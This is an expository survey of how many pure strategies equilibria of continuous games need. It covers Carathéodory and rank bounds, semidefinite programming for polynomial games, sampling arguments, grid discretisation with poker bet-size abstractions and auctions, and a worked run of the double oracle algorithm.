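Carathéodory's theorem limits how many pure strategies a moment-equivalent strategy needs. It says that if a point in m-dimensional space is a weighted average of points from some set, it is a weighted average of at most m + 1 of them. In the running example, each pure strategy y has moments (y, y²), which lie on a piece of a parabola. A mixed strategy's moments are a weighted average of points on that curve, so they lie between the parabola and the horizontal line at height 1. Any point in this region lies in a triangle with its corners on the curve, so some mixture of the three corresponding pure strategies has the same moments.

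The proof works by counting equations. Suppose a player mixes more than m + 1 actions. Keeping the m moments fixed and the weights summing to 1 imposes m + 1 linear equations on the weights. There are more weights than equations, so the player can shift the weights in some direction while satisfying them all. The player keeps shifting until a weight reaches zero, drops that action, and repeats until at most m + 1 actions remain.

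This covers mixtures of finitely many actions. *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2008) gives a topological argument for arbitrary distributions. Finite mixtures can approximate any distribution arbitrarily closely, and the set of moments they can produce is closed, so every distribution has the same moments as some finite mixture. Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, so every separable game has one in which each player mixes at most m + 1 pure strategies, where m is the number of functions of that player's choice that appear in the payoffs.

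In the running example, m is 2 for both players, so three pure strategies are enough for each. The equilibrium uses one for player 1 and two for player 2. Two are always enough in this example, because any mixture of −√E[y²] and √E[y²] has the same average square as the original mixed strategy, and the weights can be chosen to match its average too.

Parrilo shows that in a zero-sum polynomial game whose payoff has degree n in x and degree m in y, both players have optimal strategies on at most min(n, m) + 1 points. For example, if the payoff is quadratic in x and has degree 100 in y, neither player needs more than three points.

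No single bound on the number of pure strategies needed holds for all polynomial games. Gale and Gross (1958), in *A Note on Polynomial and Separable Games*, proved that for any pair of finite mixed strategies on an interval, some polynomial game has that pair as its only optimal strategies. So there is a polynomial game in which each player must mix 50 pure strategies to play optimally, although by Parrilo's bound its payoff must have degree at least 49 in each variable.

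### The rank of a game

Counting functions can overstate how many strategies a player needs. Stein and colleagues illustrate this with a polynomial game on the interval from −1 to 1 that is not zero-sum:

u₁ = 2xy + 3y³ − 2x³ − x − 3x²y²

u₂ = 2x²y² − 4y³ − x² + 4y + x²y.

The payoffs contain powers up to the third in both variables. Counting 1, x, x² and x³ as four functions gives a bound of five pure strategies for each player. (The constant function could be left out, since its average is always 1, and the bound would then be four.)

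But player 2's payoff contains x only as x², so two strategies of player 1 with the same average square, E[x²], give player 2 the same expected payoffs. Player 1's own payoff does depend on other powers of x, but in equilibrium every action in player 1's support earns the same, so player 1 can redistribute the weights among those actions without losing anything. The result is still an equilibrium as long as player 2's payoffs stay the same, which only requires preserving E[x²]. By Carathéodory's theorem, two actions are enough for that.

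Stein and colleagues turn this into a general definition. Two mixed strategies of player i are "almost payoff equivalent" if they give every *other* player the same payoff, whatever the others do. The rank ρᵢ is the dimension of player i's set of mixed strategies once strategies that are almost payoff equivalent count as one. More concretely, it is the smallest number r for which continuous functions g and h exist such that every other player's payoff has the form

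h₀(others) + g₁(sᵢ) h₁(others) + … + gᵣ(sᵢ) hᵣ(others),

where sᵢ is player i's choice. The term h₀ does not count, because player i has no influence on it. Starting from any equilibrium of a separable game, one can find another with the same payoffs in which each player mixes at most ρᵢ + 1 pure strategies.

Computing the rank of a polynomial game takes only linear algebra. In a two-player game, player 1's rank is the rank of a matrix of the coefficients in player 2's payoff, with one column for each power of x except x^0 and one row for each power of y. In the example, the ranks are 1 for player 1 and 3 for player 2, so the bounds fall from five strategies each to two for player 1 and four for player 2.

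The equilibrium that Stein and colleagues found uses even fewer pure strategies. Player 1 plays −1 with probability 0.553 and otherwise plays 0.115, while player 2 always plays 0.717. Part of the gap between the bound and this equilibrium comes from the term 3y³ in player 1's payoff, which raises the rank even though player 1 cannot affect it. Deleting the term would leave every equilibrium unchanged and lower player 2's bound to three. The rank bound also preserves the equilibrium payoffs, which is not necessary for preserving the equilibrium itself.

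The idea extends a result for finite two-player games. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003) proved in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* that the rank of each player's payoff matrix limits how many pure strategies the opponent needs in equilibrium. If each player has a thousand pure strategies but both matrices have rank 2, some equilibrium uses at most three per player.

Stein and colleagues also prove that a continuous game has finite rank if and only if it is separable, so this way of bounding supports works only for separable games. A game of infinite rank may still have a small equilibrium for other reasons. One example is the zero-sum game in which player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from the interval from −1 to 1, and player 1's payoff is e^(xy). If player 2 chooses 0, player 1 gets 1 whatever x is. If player 1 mixes −1 and 1 equally, the expected payoff is (e^y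 + e^(−y))/2, which is smallest at y = 0. These strategies therefore form an equilibrium in which player 1 uses two pure strategies and player 2 uses one.

### Solving for the moments

If payoffs depend only on moments, a program can search over moments instead of distributions. In the running example this is short enough to do by hand. Let a = E[y] and b = E[y²]. Player 1's payoff from x is (5a − 2b)x − 2x² − a, so the best reply is x = (5a − 2b)/4, which earns

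(5a − 2b)²/8 − a.

Player 2 wants to minimize this. For a given b, the best a satisfies 5a − 2b = 0.8, which makes player 1's reply 0.2 and the payoff 0.08 − a. Since a = (0.8 + 2b)/5 grows with b, player 2 should set b to its maximum, 1. Then a = 0.56 and the value is −0.48. An average square of 1 is possible only if all the probability lies on −1 and 1, and an average of 0.56 then requires probability 0.22 on −1 and 0.78 on 1.

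Higher powers make it harder to tell which lists of numbers are the moments of a probability distribution on the interval, and whether any x in the interval gives a payoff above a given level γ. Parrilo expresses both conditions with positive semidefinite matrices. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. For the two moments a and b on this interval, the conditions are that b ≤ 1 and that the matrix with rows (1, a) and (a, b) is positive semidefinite, which means b ≥ a².

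No x earns player 1 more than γ if γ minus player 1's payoff is nonnegative on the whole interval. A polynomial is nonnegative there exactly when it equals z(x) + (1 − x²)w(x), where z and w are sums of squares of polynomials. Finding z and w again means finding positive semidefinite matrices. Minimising γ under all these conditions is therefore a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a linear program that standard solvers handle efficiently. Solving this one program gives the value of the game and both players' optimal moments.

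At the optimum in the running example, γ minus player 1's payoff is 2(x − 0.2)². This is zero only at x = 0.2, so player 1 must put all the probability there. The corresponding polynomial for player 2 is 0.4(1 − y²), which is zero at −1 and 1. In general, the zeros of the two polynomials are the possible support points, and solving a system of linear equations gives their weights.

Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker listed a constructive method for such games among the open problems of game theory in 1950. Samuel Karlin wrote in 1959 that the solutions of high-degree polynomial games were "impossible to so much as describe in qualitative terms, let alone calculate". Parrilo's method solved the problem when each player chooses a single number. *Polynomial stochastic games via sum of squares optimization* (2008) extends it to zero-sum games that move between finitely many states, provided only one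 player controls the transitions.

If each player chooses several numbers, finding the value becomes NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method that works in every case. *Semidefinite Programming for Min-Max Problems and Games* (2008) approximates the value with a sequence of increasingly large semidefinite programs. Their size is the main obstacle, and *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) names scalability as a current challenge for the whole approach. Checking that a polynomial of degree 4 in 100 variables is a sum of squares requires, in general, a matrix with 5,151 rows.

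Games that are not zero-sum are harder to solve, even when each player's action is a single number. Stein and colleagues write down an optimisation problem over moments for these games too, but it is not convex, and the general-purpose solver they used on their example was error-prone because it kept stopping at local optima. Their alternative restricts both players to a grid of actions and solves a linear program for every pair of supports that the rank bound allows. For a fixed rank, the running time grows only polynomially as the grid gets finer. But with 100 grid points per player and a rank of 2, each player has 166,750 possible supports, which makes nearly 28 billion pairs.

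### Games that need infinitely many actions

An equilibrium may not have finite support when the payoff is a ratio of polynomials instead of a polynomial. Oliver Gross constructed a zero-sum game in which both players choose a number from 0 to 1 and the payoff is a continuous ratio of polynomials with rational coefficients. According to RAND's *A Rational Game on the Square*, each player's only optimal strategy is the Cantor measure, the probability distribution described by the Cantor function.

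We can draw a number from the Cantor measure by dividing the interval into thirds, tossing a coin to keep the left or right third, and repeating this forever on the third we kept. No single number has positive probability, so no list of weighted points describes this strategy. It has no density either, because the numbers it can produce form a set of total length zero.

Other games have less exotic solutions that still use infinitely many pure strategies. Glicksberg and Gross (1950), in *A Class of Games with Unique Density Function Solutions*, give a game with a rational payoff whose only solution is a pair of density functions. Glicksberg and Gross (1951), in *Continuous Games with Given Unique Solutions*, show that any two distributions on an interval are the unique solution of some continuous game, so continuous payoffs do not limit how complicated an exact equilibrium can be.

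Infinite supports also arise in contests where a player wants to beat the opponent narrowly. In an example from the lecture notes *Solving Games*, a woman arrives at a station at a random time between noon and one o'clock and leaves with the first of two suitors to arrive after her. Each suitor chooses a single arrival time in advance. If one of them arrived at exactly 12:40 with positive probability, the other would do better just before 12:40 than at 12:40. In the optimal strategy, neither arrives before 12:15, and after that the density is ½t^(−3/2), where t is the time in hours after noon. This makes the opponent indifferent between all times from 12:15 onwards.

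Colonel Blotto games are a better-known case. In *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* by Gross and Wagner (1950), two commanders divide their forces among several hills of different values. Suppose each has one unit, there are three hills of equal value, and the larger force takes each hill. In Brian Roberson's 2006 solution, each player sends a random amount to each hill, uniform between 0 and 2/3, with the three amounts always adding up to 1. A force of size x then takes a hill with probability at most 1.5x. Over the three hills, these probabilities add up to at most 1.5, so a player with one unit takes at most 1.5 hills on average and can't do better than break even against this strategy.

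Adam and colleagues cite Blotto games as continuous games whose equilibria all have uncountable supports, meaning they contain more points than an infinite list can hold. But the usual payoff jumps when one force exceeds the other, so these games are not continuous in the sense that Glicksberg's theorem requires. In their experiments, Adam and colleagues replaced the jump with a steep slope. Gross's game is a better counterexample because its payoff is continuous.

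### Finite supports are enough for approximate equilibria

Continuous games never require infinite supports if a small error is acceptable. Adam and colleagues prove that, for every ε > 0, every continuous zero-sum game has an ε-equilibrium with finite supports for both players. The payoff in any ε-equilibrium is within ε of the value of the game. Kroupa and Votroubek (2021), in *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games*, extend the existence result to general-sum games with any number of players.

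A continuous payoff on a compact set changes little when an action moves slightly, so a player can round each action to a nearby point from a finite list. For the Cantor measure, stopping after ten coin tosses gives 1,024 possible points, each within 0.00002 of where the full procedure would have ended.

Approximating the payoff instead can give much smaller supports. Any continuous payoff on an interval or a box can be approximated closely by a polynomial, and polynomial games are separable. For example, when x and y are between −1 and 1, the Taylor series of e^(xy) up to the x⁴y⁴/24 term is within 0.01 of the full function. For any mixed strategy, there is a five-point mixture with the same first four moments, and its payoff against every opponent strategy is within 0.02 of the original payoff. This works because e^(xy) is smooth, whereas a payoff with sharp corners may need a polynomial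 of very high degree.

### Bounding the support by sampling

A different argument bounds the support without assuming anything about the form of the payoffs. The player draws a sample from an optimal mixed strategy and plays the sample instead. Ingo Althöfer found this argument for zero-sum games in 1994, and Lipton and Young found it independently the same year in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*.

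Suppose the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the value is v, and the opponent has c pure strategies. Player 1 draws k pure strategies independently from an optimal mixed strategy and then mixes them with weight 1/k each, counting repeated draws separately. Against any fixed strategy of the opponent, the original mixture earns at least v on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, the probability that the sample earns v − ε or less against that strategy is at most

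e^(−2kε²).

The expected number of opponent strategies that do this well against the sample is therefore at most c·e^(−2kε²), which is below 1 if k is greater than ln(c)/(2ε²). Since the count is a whole number, it can average less than 1 only if it is 0 for some samples. Playing one of those samples guarantees more than v − ε.

For an opponent with a million strategies and ε = 0.05, the bound is 13.82/0.005, so 2,764 draws are enough. Squaring the number of strategies to a trillion doubles the bound, and halving ε quadruples it. If both players use such samples, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating.

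In a continuous game c is infinite, so the argument applies only after rounding the opponent's actions to a finite list, which adds some error. The list can be very long, because the bound on the support grows with the logarithm of c. If the opponent chooses ten numbers and each is rounded to one of 100 levels, there are 10²⁰ combinations, but the bound for ε = 0.05 is only about 9,200. The bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, even though the list grows exponentially. The same argument applies to an opponent who picks a neural network from a finite set.

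Lipton and colleagues extended the result to two-player games that are not zero-sum. If each player has n strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then for every Nash equilibrium there is an ε-equilibrium with nearly the same payoffs in which each player mixes at most about 12 ln(n)/ε² strategies with equal weights. The constant is larger because both players' samples vary at once and there is no value for a player to guarantee. With ε = 0.1, the bound is useful only when n exceeds roughly 11,000, since in smaller games it is at least n.

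Lipton and colleagues also show that about 5/ε² strategies per player can reproduce the payoffs of an equilibrium, however large the game is. Players using these strategies may have much to gain by deviating, so they suggest this approach only for players who can sign a treaty and check that the other side keeps to it.

Sampling is in effect an approximate version of Carathéodory's theorem. Each pure strategy has a vector of payoffs, one for each opponent action, and a mixture's vector is a weighted average of these. Matching the mixture's vector exactly may take one more point than there are dimensions. Matching every entry to within ε takes a number of points proportional to the logarithm of the dimension. *Tight Bounds for Approximate Carathéodory and Beyond* (2015) shows that if error is measured as straight-line distance, the number of points is proportional to 1/ε² and does not depend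 on the dimension, provided the vectors lie in a ball of fixed size.

Althöfer showed that the logarithm is necessary in general, since in some zero-sum games strategies with supports much smaller than ln n cannot achieve ε below 1/4. This limit does not apply to low-rank games, which is why three points are enough in the running example no matter how finely we divide the interval.

These arguments show that a small support exists, but a player must already know an equilibrium to sample from it. *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) replaces the random draws with a deterministic algorithm, which also starts from a given mixture. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2025) notes that finding the best mixture of at most k strategies from scratch is computationally hard. The best support can also change drastically as k increases, so a method that adds one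 strategy at a time and keeps its earlier choices may miss it.

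## How fine must a grid of actions be?

The simplest way to make a continuous game finite is to restrict each player to a grid of actions. Any method for finite games can then find an equilibrium on the grid, but a player in the original game might still gain by playing an action between the grid points.

Suppose that a player's payoff changes by at most L for each unit by which that player's own action changes, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. Suppose also that the grid has spacing h, so that no action is more than h/2 from a grid point. Now take an equilibrium of the grid game and let one player deviate to some action x between the points. The nearest grid point earns within Lh/2 of what x earns. But the player could have chosen that point in the grid game too, so it earns no more than the equilibrium strategy does. The deviation therefore gains at most Lh/2, and the grid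 equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium of the full game with

ε ≤ Lh/2.

If L is 1 and an error of 0.05 is acceptable, the grid can have a spacing of 0.1, so ten points (0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95) cover the interval from 0 to 1. With six coordinates per action, the grid has a million points, and the payoff table for two such players has a trillion entries. These figures assume that L limits the change in payoff relative to the largest change in any one coordinate. If L instead limits it per unit of straight-line distance, each coordinate needs 25 values, and the grid has about 244 million points. *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024) gives this exponential growth as a reason to look for alternatives to grids. The sampling argument in the previous section shows that an approximate equilibrium can use far fewer points, but a solver still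 has to find them.

### Where the points lie

The bound can be much larger than what a player could actually gain by leaving the grid. In the running example, with payoff 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y, the steepest slope in x is 11. Nine evenly spaced points from −1 to 1 are 0.25 apart, so every action is within 0.125 of a grid point, and the bound for player 1 is 11 × 0.125 = 1.375. On this grid player 1 cannot choose 0.2 and instead mixes 0 and 0.25, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Player 2 mixes 1 and −1, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. In the full game, player 1 could gain only 0.031 by switching to x = 0.125, and player 2 could gain nothing.

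The error is small because a smooth payoff is nearly flat around its maximum, so rounding a best response to the grid lowers the payoff only slightly. If the second derivative of the payoff in the player's own action is at most M in absolute value, and the grid includes both ends of the interval, the error is at most Mh²/8. Here M is 4 for player 1, which gives exactly 0.031. Halving the spacing now divides the error bound by four instead of two. The grid also makes player 1 mix two actions where the true equilibrium uses one, so a mixture in a grid solution may only approximate an action missing from the grid.

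Placing the nine points at the midpoints of nine equal cells reduces the largest distance from an action to the nearest grid point from 0.125 to 0.111, which improves the Lipschitz bound. But exploitability rises from 0.031 to 0.109, mainly because the grid no longer contains −1 and 1, the actions player 2 wants to play.

A grid that contains the exact equilibrium can also have equilibria that are poor solutions to the full game. Suppose both players may use only −1, 0.2 and 1, which include every action played in the true equilibrium. Player 1's only alternatives to 0.2 are then −1 and 1, and both are poor. Player 2 can therefore put any probability from 0.54 to 0.94 on y = 1 without giving player 1 a reason to switch, and all of these are equilibria on the grid. At 0.54, player 1 could gain 0.72 in the full game by choosing x = −0.4. A grid therefore also needs actions that neither player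 uses in equilibrium, because deviations to those actions rule out bad solutions.

### Games with several moves

In a sequential game, unlike a one-shot game, later players may see an action that lies off the grid and have to respond to it, but the grid solution doesn't specify how. Rounding the action to a nearby grid point supplies a response, but errors can then accumulate because every later decision is based on a slightly wrong record of earlier play.

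Kroer and Sandholm (2015), in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, derived the first general bounds for such games. An extensive-form game is a tree of moves in which players may lack information about earlier moves, and chance may also move, for example by dealing cards. Kroer and Sandholm assign each off-grid action to a grid action and let the players respond as they would to that one. Any Nash equilibrium of the grid game then becomes an ε-equilibrium of the full game, with

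ε = maxᵢ (2Rᵢ + W Σ eₖ over levels where i moves) + 2W Σ eₖ over levels where chance moves.

Here Rᵢ measures how much rounding can change player i's final payoff, W is the largest payoff in the game, and eₖ is the error that rounding causes in the chance probabilities at level k of the tree. The chance errors add up over the levels. The payoff error appears only once, but it can also grow with the length of the game. Suppose players make ten continuous choices in a row, chance plays no part, and the final payoff changes by at most 1 per unit of each choice. Rounding all ten choices can change the payoff by up to 5h, so ε is 10h. Keeping ε to 0.05 then requires 200 grid points per choice, which gives the tree about 10²³ sequences of moves.

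The theorem requires the game to continue in the same way after every action in an interval, except that payoffs and chance probabilities may vary. Kroer and Sandholm also prove that if these vary at a limited rate, and any continuous chance events are uniformly distributed, the grid of cell midpoints minimises their error bound, though the running example shows that it may not minimise the actual error. When payoff errors follow a piecewise linear function, finding the best grid of a given size is NP-hard, and Kroer and Sandholm give an integer program for it.

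Adding points to the grid can make the resulting equilibrium more exploitable. Kroer and Sandholm note that even the best equilibrium from a fine version of a game can be more exploitable than the worst one from a coarse version. For example, suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, scissors beats paper for 5 points and the other wins count 1. If both players may use only rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper in the full game, so exploitability, the sum of these gains, is 2. If both may use rock and paper, they both play paper. Each could then gain 5 by switching to scissors, so exploitability rises to 10. With a Lipschitz payoff, the error still shrinks to zero as the grid spacing does, but it may increase at some steps.

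### Bet sizes in poker

No-limit Texas hold'em is the best-studied case. A player may bet any whole number of chips up to all they have left, and the two-player version has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Poker programs have usually solved a smaller game, called a betting abstraction, that allows only a few bet sizes. Kroer and Sandholm describe one with bets of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 times the pot, plus going all-in, which at the start of a hand is about 133 times the pot.

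These sizes are much closer together at the low end, although the theorem favours even spacing. Kroer and Sandholm suggest that the theorem's conditions fail, because a small bet leaves chips for further raises and a large one may not, so play continues differently after each. The odds a bet offers also change faster with its size when the bet is small. A player who calls a bet of x pots risks x to win 1 + x, and breaks even by winning with probability x/(1 + 2x). Increasing the bet from 0.5 to 1 pot moves this probability from 25% to 33%, while increasing it from 5 to 5.5 pots moves it only from 45.5% to 45.8%.

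An opponent can still make a bet that the abstraction leaves out. If the defender treats it as the nearest bet on the grid, the opponent can easily exploit the sharp cut-off between sizes. Suppose a bluff wins the pot if the defender folds and always loses if the defender calls. To make a bluff of x pots earn nothing on average, the defender must call with probability 1/(1 + x), which is 2/3 for half a pot and 1/2 for a full pot. If the grid contains only these two sizes, the defender treats a bet of 0.74 pots as 0.5 and a bet of 0.76 pots as 1. The opponent can then bet 0.74 with good hands, which the defender calls too often, and 0.76 with bluffs, which the defender calls too rarely. Each bluff earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.12 pots on average.

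Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, addressed this by choosing at random between the neighbouring bets. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2013), in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, found that the earlier mappings were still highly exploitable and proposed the pseudo-harmonic rule. It treats a bet x between grid bets A and B, all in fractions of the pot, as A with probability

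f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)),

and otherwise as B. For a bet of 0.75 between 0.5 and 1, this is 0.375/0.875, or about 0.43.

The rule comes from the solutions of simplified poker games, and the bluffing example shows why it has this form. A defender who calls bets of 0.5 and 1 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/2 will call a bet of 0.75 with probability 0.43 × 2/3 + 0.57 × 1/2 = 0.571, which equals 1/1.75, the probability that makes bluffing at this size unprofitable. The same holds for any A, B and x, because f(x) is the weight on A at which the weighted average of the calling probabilities 1/(1 + A) and 1/(1 + B) equals 1/(1 + x).

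Ganzfried and Sandholm found that their rule was much less exploitable than earlier ones and performed about as well against programs from the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. They also found that a program can do better when its abstraction includes suboptimal actions and leaves out optimal ones.

### When the pot size is wrong

A sensible response to one bet can still lead to mistakes later in the hand. The program Claudico used the pseudo-harmonic rule in 2015 against four top professionals and lost by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes two hands with this problem. In one, the rule mapped an opponent's raise to a smaller size, so Claudico looked up a strategy for a hand in which it had put in about 7,000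 chips, when it had actually put in close to 10,000. It folded, although it had about a 33% chance of winning against the opponent's actual hand and needed only about 25% to justify a call.

In the other poker hand, an opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest raise on the grid. The rule had about a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and it did. Claudico later folded a strong hand after committing three-quarters of its chips. Such errors can grow during a hand because later bets depend on the size of the pot. Ganzfried concluded that a better mapping would not be enough, because any abstraction small enough to solve has gaps. Some programs from the University of Alberta tried to correct the error in the pot size by making bets they would not otherwise have made.

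Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, instead add the opponent's actual bet to the game during play and solve the rest of the hand from there. This is harder than in chess, because with hidden information the right strategy can depend on what the opponent could have earned in other parts of the game. They illustrate this with a coin that only player 1 sees. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 if it is heads and loses $0.50 if it is tails, or let player 2 guess which side is up. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time. If the two sale payoffs are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, although the guessing game has not changed. Their method therefore lets the opponent leave the new subgame and take a payoff equal to an estimate of what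 they could earn under the original strategy.

To measure the benefit, they used a smaller poker game in which one player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, while the other's abstraction lacked the 0.75 bet. The table gives the second player's exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Response to the missing bet | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmonic rule | 1,465 |
| Solving again, simplest safe method | 150.2 |
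| Solving again, best method | 119.1 |

For comparison, someone who folds every hand of ordinary two-player hold'em loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Leaving out one bet size between two close neighbours therefore led to large losses against a perfect opponent, even with a carefully designed rounding rule. Brown and Sandholm used their techniques in Libratus, which beat four top professionals by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. The initial grid can be coarse in this approach because it only needs enough good bets to estimate what the opponent could earn.

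### Bids in auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. A bidder's payoff jumps when their bid overtakes another, so the payoff has no finite Lipschitz constant L and the basic bound does not apply.

We can still get a bound, because raising a bid can turn a loss into a win but never a win into a loss. If we round a bid up to the next grid point instead of to the nearest one, the higher bid beats every rival that the original beat and costs at most one grid step more. It may also beat additional rivals, which does no harm if the prize is worth at least the higher bid. If the prize is worth less than that, the original bid could have earned at most one grid step, so bidding zero does nearly as well. In Sion and Wolfe's game, neither rounding direction is safe, because sending more force to the first battlefield can turn a win into a loss or a loss into a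 win.

Bidders also have private information, such as their own value for the prize, so a pure strategy is a rule that gives a bid for every value. With 64 possible values and 64 possible bids, there are 64⁶⁴ such rules, or more than 10¹¹⁵. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner, 2022) avoids listing them by representing a strategy as a 64 × 64 table, where each entry is the probability that the bidder has a certain value and makes a certain bid. Each row must add up to the probability of its value, and the expected payoff is linear in the bidder's own table.

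Their method, SODA, starts from random tables. In each round it computes how much every combination of value and bid would earn against the other bidders' current tables, then shifts probability towards the bids that earn more. In an auction with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the exact equilibrium is for each bidder to bid half their value. On a 20-by-20 grid, the learned probabilities concentrated near those bids.

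For single-object auctions, Bichler and colleagues prove that an ε-equilibrium of the discretised auction is also an approximate equilibrium of the original auction, with an error of at most ε plus a term proportional to the spacing of the values and bids. The theorem covers first-price and second-price auctions and their all-pay versions, in which losers also pay, and it allows bidders' values to be correlated. They also show that if the learning algorithm SODA converges under a suitable schedule of step sizes, it reaches an equilibrium of the discretised game, but they do not prove that it will converge.

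With 64 points per dimension on an ordinary laptop processor, SODA and related gradient methods took 11 to 16 seconds for an auction with two bidders and correlated information. A bidder who used the learned strategy against the known equilibrium earned 0.2% to 0.4% less than by playing the equilibrium strategy. An earlier method with neural networks took 15 minutes, and its strategy earned 0.2% less. In another auction, with three bidders and a prize of unknown common value, one gradient method finished in 7 to 9 seconds, while most of the other gradient methods took several minutes.

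These losses measure how well the learned strategy does against equilibrium opponents, not how much an opponent could gain against it. A small loss can also hide large differences in behaviour. In the common-value auction, the Frank–Wolfe method lost almost nothing, but its bids had a root-mean-square error of 0.196 because it bid badly when the bidder's information suggested a low value and little was at stake.

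The evidence is weaker for auctions of several items. In one first-price example, two local bidders each want one item and a third bidder wants both. No exact equilibrium was available for comparison. Within 30 seconds, SODA's Frank–Wolfe variant found strategies from which no bidder could gain more than 0.01% by deviating. That bound holds only on the grid, and the theorem does not apply to this auction.

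A grid can also change the auction. Bids on a grid tie with positive probability, so the tie-breaking rule matters. Bichler and colleagues chose a rule under which nobody wins a tie because it worked better than picking a winner at random. They also cite auction models that have an equilibrium when discretised but none in the continuous version. A grid can therefore create false equilibria, as the truncated price interval did in the earlier pricing example.

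A fine grid hurts a bidder less if the bidder can see how other bids would have done. *Learning to Bid Without Knowing your Value* (Feng, Podimata and Syrgkanis, 2018) studies a bidder who learns the prize's value only after winning, but always finds out how likely each bid was to win. The bound on the algorithm's regret (how much less it earns than the best fixed bid) grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of bids. Going from 100 possible bids to 10,000 raises the bound by a factor of 1.4, compared with 10 for a standard method that learns only from the bids it makes. The result covers one bidder's earnings and does not show that several such learners reach an equilibrium.

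### Fixed grids against learned ones

Choosing a good fixed grid is somewhat circular, because the best actions to include depend on the solution. The most direct evidence for adapting the grid comes from Brown and Sandholm's poker experiment, where adding the opponent's actual bet during play reduced exploitability by a factor of about 12 compared with using the same starting abstraction unchanged.

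Other methods let the points move during training. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* argues that fixed grids waste samples because the learner has to discover from play that neighbouring bets have similar effects, and that finer grids need larger networks. Its algorithm learns both the bet sizes and their probabilities. After training on a single GPU, it played full no-limit hold'em about as well as the latest Slumbot, an improved version of the program that won the 2018 computer poker competition. In smaller sequential games, it matched or beat the final strategies of PSRO with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. But the neural baselines in its one-shot tests do not include the same algorithm on a fixed grid, so those tests do not show how much moving the points helps.

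## How does the double oracle method choose the strategies to mix?

The double oracle algorithm starts with as little as one strategy per player and adds a strategy only when it is a best response to the solution found so far, whereas a fixed grid sets all its actions in advance. An "oracle" is any procedure that takes the opponent's mixture and returns a best response to it, and the algorithm needs one for each player. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the algorithm in 2003 for planning problems in which an adversary controls the costs. Their version handles finite games, including ones too large to write out as a table. Adam and colleagues extended it to continuous two-player zero-sum games.

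### The steps

The algorithm keeps a finite set of strategies for each player and repeats four steps.

1. Solve the restricted game, in which both players may use only the strategies in their sets. Call the solution (p, q).
2. Search the full game for player 1's best response x′ to q and player 2's best response y′ to p.
3. Compute the upper bound U(x′, q) and the lower bound U(p, y′).
4. If the bounds differ by at most ε, stop and return (p, q). Otherwise add x′ and y′ to the sets and go back to step 1.

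Step 1 is a linear program. If the sets contain x₁, …, xₘ and y₁, …, yₙ, player 1 looks for weights p₁, …, pₘ that are nonnegative, add up to 1, and make v as large as possible subject to

Σₐ pₐ u(xₐ, y_b) ≥ v for every b from 1 to n.

Player 2's weights come from the mirror image of this program.

The bounds in step 3 hold for the value of the full game. No strategy of player 2 does better against p than y′, so player 1 can guarantee at least U(p, y′) by playing p. Similarly, q holds player 1 to at most U(x′, q). The gap between the bounds equals the exploitability of (p, q), so the algorithm computes its error at every iteration, provided that the oracles find best responses in the full game.

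In tests with one-dimensional strategies, Adam and colleagues found best responses by trying every point on a fine grid, but the linear program covers only the strategies in the sets. With 1,000 grid points per player, solving the game over the whole grid would require a table with a million entries, while finding a best response takes 1,000 payoff evaluations for each strategy the opponent mixes.

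### A run on the worked example

In the running example, player 1 receives 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y, and the value of the game is −0.48. The algorithm starts with x = 0 and y = 0 and proceeds as follows, with probabilities in brackets.

| Step | Player 1's solution | Player 2's solution | Restricted value | Lower and upper bound | Gap | New strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1, 0 | 1 | y = 1 |
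| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1, 0.125 | 1.125 | x = 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 (0.556), 0.75 (0.444) | 0 (0.5), 1 (0.5) | −0.5 | −1.833, −0.219 | 1.615 | x = 0.375, y = −1 |
| 4 | 0 (0.467), 0.375 (0.533) | 1 (0.775), −1 (0.225) | −0.55 | −0.55, −0.480 | 0.070 | x = 0.1875 |

At the fourth step player 2 is already close to the equilibrium weights of 0.78 and 0.22.

The gap grows for two steps and then drops sharply. At step 3, player 2 may use only 0 and 1, and player 1 plays 0.75 almost half the time. This is reasonable in the restricted game, but in the full game player 2 can reply with −1 and push player 1's payoff down to −1.833. Once −1 is added to player 2's set, player 1 stops playing 0.75. Adam and colleagues note that the gap can rise in finite games too.

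We can keep the bounds from getting worse by saving the best lower and upper bounds found so far, along with the strategies that achieved them. After step 3, the best lower bound is still −1, from x = 0, and the best upper bound is −0.219, from player 2's new mixture. Together, these two strategies have an exploitability of 0.78, about half that of the pair from step 3.

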